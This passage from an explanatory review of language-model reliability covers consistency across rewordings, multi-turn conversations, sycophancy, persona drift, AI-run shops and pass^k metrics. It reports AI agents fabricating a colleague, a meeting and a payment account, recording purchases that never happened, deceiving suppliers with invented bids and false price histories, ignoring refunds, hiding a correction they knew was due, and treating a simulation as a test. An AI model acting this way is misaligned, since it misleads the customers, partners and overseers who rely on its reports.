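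Taking the majority answer across different wordings does not solve this. The majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original wording in only eight of 52 comparisons, which covered 13 models on four benchmarks.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a method without a vote. They told each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give a single answer. On a subset of SimpleQA, this increased the share of right answers for six of seven models, but the results for wrong answers were less encouraging. Faghih and colleagues present the method as a partial remedy.

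| Share of SimpleQA questions | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right minus wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | −4.6 → −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | −45.6 → −72.3 |

GPT-4.1 made a small but real gain. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29, because it abstained far less often. Qwen 3 8B and the three models missing from the table show the same pattern. The last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does, and by that measure rephrasing made five of the seven models worse. GPT-4o was the only model that lost right answers, but its score improved because its wrong answers fell by more. Under right-or-wrong grading, rephrasing would appear to help the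 five models it made worse and to hurt GPT-4o.

Asking a question in several wordings is more useful as a warning that the answer may be wrong. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's labels conflicted for 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and for 54% of the rest, so its original answer was right about 84% of the time when all the wordings agreed and about 57% of the time when they conflicted. On SimpleQA, its original answer was right 41% of the time when the wordings agreed and 33% of the time when they conflicted, so GPT-4.1 had usually failed to give the right answer even when every wording led to the same label.

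## Staying consistent through a conversation

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so each new answer has to fit them as well as the facts. The game of twenty questions shows how this can go wrong. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start, say a teapot, and bases every answer on it.

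A chat model can play twenty questions without choosing an object at the start. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, published in Nature, that its answers only need to agree with the earlier ones. Suppose it has answered that the object isn't alive, is smaller than a car and belongs in a kitchen. A teapot, a spoon and a toaster all still fit. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits, perhaps the teapot. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply, which runs the model again on the same conversation. The model will then sometimes name a different object that also fits, such as the spoon, which could not happen if it had settled on the teapot at the start.

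The test can rule out a fixed choice if the model names two different objects, but it can't confirm one. At a temperature near 0, a model may name the teapot every time just because "teapot" is the most probable continuation of that conversation.

### The model as an improviser

Shanahan and colleagues use the game to explain how a chat model plays any character. The model's input begins with a description of a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. The conversation then adds to the description and can overwrite it, so a user can lead the model to play a character its developers never intended. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for one. On this account, the conversations had come to resemble familiar stories about rejected lovers and rogue machines, and the model was continuing those stories rather than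 revealing a hidden personality.

They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. More precisely, they say it maintains a "superposition" of characters, a probability distribution over all those that fit the conversation so far. Each reply rules some of them out, as each answer in the game rules out objects. For example, the invented nurse Anna Reid has no training city until someone asks. Once the model answers "In Leeds", characters who trained in Glasgow no longer fit.

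The account also changes how to describe a false statement. A person may say something false by mistake, to deceive, or out of a habit of making things up. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model has no beliefs or intentions, so only making things up applies to it literally. But it can play a character who is mistaken or dishonest. If its training data ends before the 2022 World Cup final, a model playing a knowledgeable assistant will name France as the champions, as a well-informed person would have done before the final. A model instructed to sell overpriced cars plays a dishonest dealer.

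They propose telling these cases apart by behaviour. Made-up answers vary in meaning when the user regenerates them, while mistaken ones stay the same. Semantic entropy relies on the same idea. A dishonest character's answers may also stay the same, but they should change depending on what the listener knows. The dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester can expose these lies by playing both buyers.

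Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and say that the effect of further training is unclear. They acknowledge that role-play can still cause harm, since a model with access to a bank account can move real money while playing a part. They also concede that a program could easily commit to an object by recording it in a monologue that the user can't see. Many chat models now produce hidden reasoning before they answer, so this objection can be tested.

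### Whether hidden reasoning fixes the choice

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as hosts of a game in which the host picks a secret word, shows a blank for each letter and fills in the letters that the player guesses. In the test, on 25 November 2025, Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed it choosing GALAXY. When the player guessed the letter A, Gemini's reasoning used JUNGLE instead, and it answered that there was no A. It had lost its first word because the software discarded its reasoning after each turn, as standard chat interfaces did at the time. All three products played as if they had a word, and admitted that they had none only when the researchers challenged them.

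Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without private memory can't play properly. Suppose the visible pattern is "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "lake", and the player guesses M. The right reply is yes for "game" and no for "lake". The model sees only the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it gives "yes" the same probability in both and can't be right every time. The argument assumes that the secret could have been either word. A program that always plays "lake" needs no memory, because it can work out the same word each turn. The proof therefore shows only that a model without private memory can't keep a freely chosen secret.

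For a larger test, they let each game run for four turns and then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, trying the one revealed in the first copy and four more that also fit. The model passed if it confirmed only the revealed word and hadn't given it away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. There were 50 runs per condition.

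| Consistent runs | Hangman: no memory | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private note | Patient: no memory | Patient: reasoning kept | Patient: private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

Keeping the hidden reasoning largely solved Hangman, as did a private note, usually under 100 tokens, that the model rewrote at every turn. The patient was harder to play, partly because Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness. Four commercial and academic memory systems generally helped little because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret never appears there. One system, for example, saved that the user wanted to guess the letter H.

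*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model commits to a choice it hasn't stated. If a model has picked a number from 1 to 10, and ten copies of the conversation each ask about a different number, the probabilities of a "yes" should add up to 1. Across 17 models, the failure to keep an unstated choice persisted at larger sizes.

Some products have since changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude can build on its reasoning from earlier turns if the developer's software sends that reasoning back. The model can then keep the same secret word from one turn to the next, if it wrote the word down in its reasoning. Consistency now depends partly on that software, so two applications built on the same model may play the game differently.

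### When a request arrives in pieces

A model can also lose track of a task when the user explains it gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions came from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. One problem is to work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one detail per turn.

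A model that answers before the prompt mentions the melting will output three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is five hours. A model that has already answered three hours then has to change its answer to be correct.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived whole. The models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording and splitting explain little of the loss.

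Comparing the ten runs of each instruction separates lost ability from lost reliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which is close to the best run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

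Under these measures, most kinds of loss count as unreliability. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 100 or 0. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs when given it all at once, but in only five when given it in pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. "Lost reliability" therefore means that the model can still solve the problem but often doesn't.

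The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and rely on their own earlier wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the instruction came all at once, but left it at around 30 when the instruction was split across turns. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the whole instruction and 59% with the split one, which rose to 77% if the user restated everything at the end.

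The newest of the 15 models date from spring 2025, so the 39% figure does not apply to the models of late 2026. The method is still a good test for human-like roles, because customers and interviewers rarely say everything in their first message.

### When the user keeps insisting

Other conversations go wrong because the user keeps insisting on something false. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes an experiment with seven models, published in Scientific Reports. When users repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics, which fits the theory that models guess most where training data is scarce. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Four models, including GPT-4o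 and DeepSeek-R1, corrected every error when given a second chance.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as most persuadable, but mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, says the same faults remained unfixed over the three years of the study. The experiment can't show whether current models still have them, since the newest model tested came out in January 2025.

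In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in September. A second language model played a user who held a false belief, never gave in and made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. It could choose from 24 tactics, such as appeals to authority or emotion. One set of 100 questions contained false factual assumptions, and another 100 rested on stereotypes. A model counted as having "collapsed" only if it asserted the false claim outright as a general truth.

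The published collapse rates include questions for which the model never gave the correct fact. The table's factual results exclude these questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Stated the fact at first | Then gave it up by turn 5 | Then gave it up by turn 25 | Affirmed a stereotype by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 45 | 91 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 42 | 84 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 39 | 71 | 21 |
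| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 23 | 63 | 20 |

In one run, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Among models with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the cases of giving in that Tang and colleagues analysed. In Shanahan and colleagues' terms, this behaviour resembles that of a character who deceives more than that of one who is mistaken.

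Few real users argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the last columns are more a stress test than a prediction of how the models would behave in ordinary use. The marking is also imperfect, since Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, and agreed with a human on 88% of a sample of 100 turns.

A false claim can continue to affect answers after the user withdraws it, because it remains in the conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested 14 combinations of seven small open models and two sets of questions. When the user retracted the claim or the model was told to ignore it, no more than 3 of the 14 returned to normal by a strict standard. Deleting the claim from the conversation restored all 14.

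Other models recover more easily. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked models that had accepted a wrong answer for the right one. Llama 3.2 3B gave it in 16 of 46 cases with the argument still in the conversation, and in 42 of 46 when only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement remained. But six larger models on commercial servers gave the right answer in 79 of 87 cases with the full conversation and in 75 of 87 after a fresh start. Opening a new chat is therefore a sensible precaution with a small model, but it may make no difference with a larger one.

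### What a flip rate hides

Many studies summarise a model's behaviour under pressure as a flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user objects. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the user responds to every answer with "Are you sure?" The first model corrects 12 of its 20 mistakes, while the second changes 12 of its right answers to wrong ones. Both have a flip rate of 12%, but the first now has 92 right answers and the second has 68.

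Some answers that change after a user objects would have changed anyway. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) therefore compared each conversation with an identical one that lacked the objection, and counted only the difference. They made about 760,000 of these comparisons with eleven recent models. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection. An ordinary flip rate would have counted such changes as effects of the user's objection.

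The kind of objection mattered too. On 240 short moral scenarios, users either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without giving an opinion. The models that yielded most to opinions were not the ones that yielded most to disputes, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. A fairly confident opposite opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38 percentage points, while mild doubt raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work.

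A model should change its answer when it receives new evidence, and a user who repeats a claim adds none. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models make this distinction. They added a claim supporting a wrong option to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. Four recent models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. The models were responding to apparent evidence, although they gave a user's bare assertion too much weight.

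A model with a low flip rate may also be rejecting correct suggestions. In a further test, half the suggestions were right and corrected a mistake by the model. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions to resist the user also made models less responsive to good sources.

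Researchers disagree about why models give in. Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would see the answer, not the user. This made little difference, which counts against the idea that models yield to please their audience. Tang and colleagues favour that idea because the model's reasoning often still contained the correct answer, and because emotional appeals, which carry no evidence about traffic lights, were the tactic most closely linked to the model weakening its position. The link to emotion is uncertain, since the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. The correct answers in the reasoning are harder to explain another way. Models may change an answer quickly because they give too much weight to the user's claim, but give in during a long argument for a reason closer to appeasement.

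These results seem to conflict with Queen and Zou's retest, which found that newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged. The length and style of the challenge probably explain much of the difference. Most earlier tests used a single objection or a short script. Tang and colleagues used a simulated user that answered the model's arguments, and found that this caused many more collapses than scripted messages did. GPT-5.6 Terra affirmed none of the stereotypes within five turns but a fifth of them within 25. Newer models may well keep their answers after a simple "Are you sure?" but still give in during a long argument.

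The same retest found that models now fit their praise to the user's preference more than before. A flip rate cannot detect this, because an opinion about a poem has no right answer. For a model playing a teacher or an editor, this may be a more serious fault than flipping answers.

### Drifting out of character

A model can lose its character even when nobody is arguing with it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, by examining their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then averaged the activations for each role, and separately for the model's default behaviour as a helpful assistant. Subtracting the average across all roles from the assistant average gives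 a direction they call the Assistant Axis. The position of an answer's activations along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving like its default self.

The axis closely matches the main dimension along which the roles differ, and the default assistant is near one end of it. This qualifies Shanahan and colleagues' view that a model is "role-play all the way down", with no character of its own. The assistant may be a role too, but in a finished chat model it has a distinct position among the roles.

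Lu and colleagues then altered the activations directly. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A researcher who wants a simulated participant might welcome such a biography, but in a customer adviser it would be a hallucination. A model running a shop once mistook itself for a person in much the same way.

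Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis too. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the three models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with programming or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

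The model's position on the axis depended more on the latest message than on its previous position, so its drift was not simply a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, so a practical question could bring the model back toward the assistant. Distance from the assistant doesn't determine which character the model takes on. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

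To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each of several layers of the model, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit vector along the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction. If the position is 7, nothing changes. When test prompts used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

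This research concerns drift away from the default assistant, but a model playing Anna Reid can also fail by slipping back into it. Lu and colleagues observed that models in roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, typically still identified themselves as AI. In their conversations, requests for checklists and practical instructions kept models close to the assistant, so an interviewer who asks the nurse for a checklist may get an answer from the assistant instead. Activation capping would probably make this worse, because it holds the model close to the default assistant.

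## A model running a shop and models answering customers

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, already had a simulated version of the job and wanted to see how a model would manage a real one. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment.

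Anthropic nicknamed the model Claudius. According to its instructions, the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", but also described it as a digital agent and specified that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

Claudius could search the web, change the prices on the iPad and talk to its customers, Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat program Slack. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking Andon Labs to restock the shop. The tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the model.

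A month of trading produces more text than a model can process at once, so Claudius kept notes on matters such as its balance and expected cash flow, and looked them up later. Notes can prolong a mistake, because a false note looks just like a true one when the model reads it back.

### From a payment account to a blue blazer

Customers paid through Venmo, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Anthropic does not explain how this happened, but Claudius seems to have guessed instead of abstaining, as language models often do.

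On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in the cartoon The Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

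On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel, and Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes soon recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After giving staff this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

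Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. It mentions that the setup was partly deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack when its instructions said email. The instructions may also have contributed by describing an owner with a name and a home office, which suit a human shopkeeper better than a program. Once the conversation included a colleague called Sarah and a contract signed in person, replying as a human fit the text even better. If this explanation is right, the episode was a case of persona drift, but a single episode can't confirm it.

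### Which failures were hallucinations

Claudius also lost money, mostly for reasons unrelated to hallucination. It turned down $100 for six cans of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without researching the cost and sold the cubes at a loss.

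| What Claudius did | Kind of failure | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Told customers to pay an invented account | Hallucination | The real account details |
| Reported a conversation with Sarah | Hallucination | A staff list |
| Promised to deliver goods in a blazer | Hallucination | Its own instructions |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Inconsistency | Its own announcement |
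| Sold metal cubes below cost | Poor judgement | The supplier's price |
| Passed up $100 for drinks costing $15 | Poor judgement | A web search |

Selling a tungsten cube at a low price was a bad deal for the shop, but it was not a hallucination, because a shop can set any price and the customer was told the real one. The discount codes were an inconsistency rather than a hallucination. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to stop, but it did not keep to either policy.

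The failures need different remedies. Software can compare a payment account with the correct one before a message goes out, but checking facts won't make a shopkeeper accept a good offer. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests. That could explain the discounts, but not why it turned down a profitable offer for Irn-Bru.

### Better tools, then bigger shops

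By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines and more than 500 users, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A second report on the office shop, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), followed in December. By then, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model, and the shop had expanded to New York and London.

Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and suppliers, set reminders, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

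Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Their effect is hard to measure because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and customers had also grown tired of haggling.

A second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, managed Claudius with much less success. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them. One of its motivational messages gave a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80.

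Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until someone mentioned a 1958 US law against trading onion futures. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. During a vote on a name for the manager, it accepted one employee's unsupported account of how colleagues had voted and announced that a man called Mihir was now the chief executive. Anthropic also let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test the system, and they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

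*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought humans could hardly run the office machine better. The article gives no sales or error figures to support this view, and Petersson has an interest in the product. It also reports a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

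Vendo's false notes resemble Claudius's note of a meeting with security, but they are more dangerous to a business because they look ordinary. An employee will question a model's claim that it will make a delivery wearing a blazer, but has no reason to check a note saying that someone has already bought the name badges.

Models still show uneven judgement when they run larger businesses. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of how Mona, the AI manager of an Andon Labs café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco was short of customers and losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

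The newest models have also tried starting real businesses. From 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business that sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so the test is better evidence of how the models spend money than of whether they could run a business for a year.

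### False statements that are not mistakes

Andon Labs' benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, covers one simulated year. Each model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its final bank balance. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds.

Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, a record at the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) explains that it invented rival bids to get better prices from suppliers. Like the Venmo account, the bids were false, but they could help the model if suppliers believed them. Opus 5 also reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests, with no clear penalty. Over six games against other models, it paid its customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

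All three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories and misrepresented terms the supplier had already agreed to. In Shanahan and colleagues' terms, this is a character who lies rather than one who makes things up. Better fact-checking inside the model would not stop this and might make the lies more convincing.

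Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on this simulation in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognized the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it placed orders too small for the wholesale discount. Everyone it dealt with was in fact simulated, so its low rank may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

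### Two policies that did not exist

A chatbot that answers customers has less freedom than a model running a shop, but it speaks for a company. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a passenger could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow claims after the journey.

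The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, came before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result.

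Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, which was another part of the same site. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot works.

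Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the technology behind its chatbot. The conversation took place just before ChatGPT's release, and the false answer may have come from a badly written script. People often cite the case as an AI hallucination, but nobody has established that it was one. The tribunal did establish that the website gave two incompatible answers to one question.

The second incident did involve a language model. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam" saying that a subscription covered only one device. Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy did not exist. The answer spread online, and some users said they were cancelling. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then said publicly that customers could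 use several machines and that the bot had been wrong. The company was looking into whether a recent security change had caused the logouts.

Cursor's invented rule was harder to check than Air Canada's. A traveller who followed the link would have found Air Canada's correct policy, but Cursor users had no page that would have shown the rule was false. Cursor's reply was also more believable because it explained a fault that users could see for themselves, and it carried a human name and no AI label. Cursor corrected the error and began to label AI replies from support, while Air Canada fought the claim. In both cases the customer had no reason to doubt an official answer, so only the company could have prevented the harm.

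### Why an average success rate misleads

A company whose support bot handles 90% of cases correctly might still want to know whether a customer who asks again, or another customer with the same problem, will get the same treatment. τ-bench, a 2024 test from the software company Sierra, includes a measure of this consistency. A model serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, following a written policy and using tools to look up and change records. Software then compares the final records with the correct ones.

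The measure, pass^k, is the probability that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If p is the chance of success on a given task and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

If a model has p = 0.9 on every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Many tests of ability instead use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same model, pass@8 is almost 100%. A programmer who can test eight attempts and keep the one that works may care about pass@8, but a customer receives only one answer.

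Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in eight runs, for instance, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 75%.

The 43% figure depends on the failures being spread evenly. Two models with the same average can differ greatly:

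| | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, never on the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A company would find the second model easier to work with, because once staff know which ten tasks it fails, they can handle those themselves. The first model could fail on any task, so staff would have to check all of its work. On a busy day, both models will still fail about one customer in ten, regardless of how consistent they are.

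The same arithmetic applies within a single job. An order in Claudius's shop involved finding a supplier, setting a price, taking payment, buying the goods and recording the purchase. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time and any failure spoils the order, only 59% of orders succeed.

Even pass^k treats all failures alike. Underpricing a bag of crisps and giving away the entire stock each count as one failed task.

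### Whether reliability has kept up with ability

Recent gains in the ability of AI agents have brought only small improvements in reliability, according to the most direct study of the question, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They measured consistency across repeated runs separately from average accuracy, as well as how well agents coped with small changes to a task, whether their failures were predictable, and how much harm the failures did.

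It matters to measure consistency separately from accuracy because consistency partly depends on accuracy. Two runs of a task have the same outcome 50% of the time when the success rate is 50%, and 82% of the time when it is 90%, so a rise in raw agreement could just reflect higher accuracy.

More recent results from programming look better. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. There were 21 tasks, so each had three runs, and the model solved 20 of them at least once. One task therefore accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two fell on one or two tasks. All three runs succeeded on the remaining 18 or 19 tasks, a pass^3 of 86% or 90%. If the failures had been spread evenly across the tasks, pass^3 would have been 78%. Fable 5.1 was closer to the second model in the table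 above than to the first, at least on tasks of this kind.

The results in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* are more mixed. Its leaderboard shows a margin beside each average, which indicates how much the runs differed.

| Model | Average final balance | Margin | Margin as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 19% |
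| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 7% |

Earnings rose by 61% and became steadier from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but barely rose and became more erratic from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5. Each average comes from only five runs, so either change in steadiness could be luck. The averages also have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that.

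High scores on general tests don't yet guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. All six fell short of the group's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

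## Moral judgements when a scenario is reworded

When a question is reworded, models often change answers they should have kept. Studies of moral judgement have found the opposite fault, where changing a few words reverses the meaning of a story but hardly changes the model's rating.

### A correlation of 0.95

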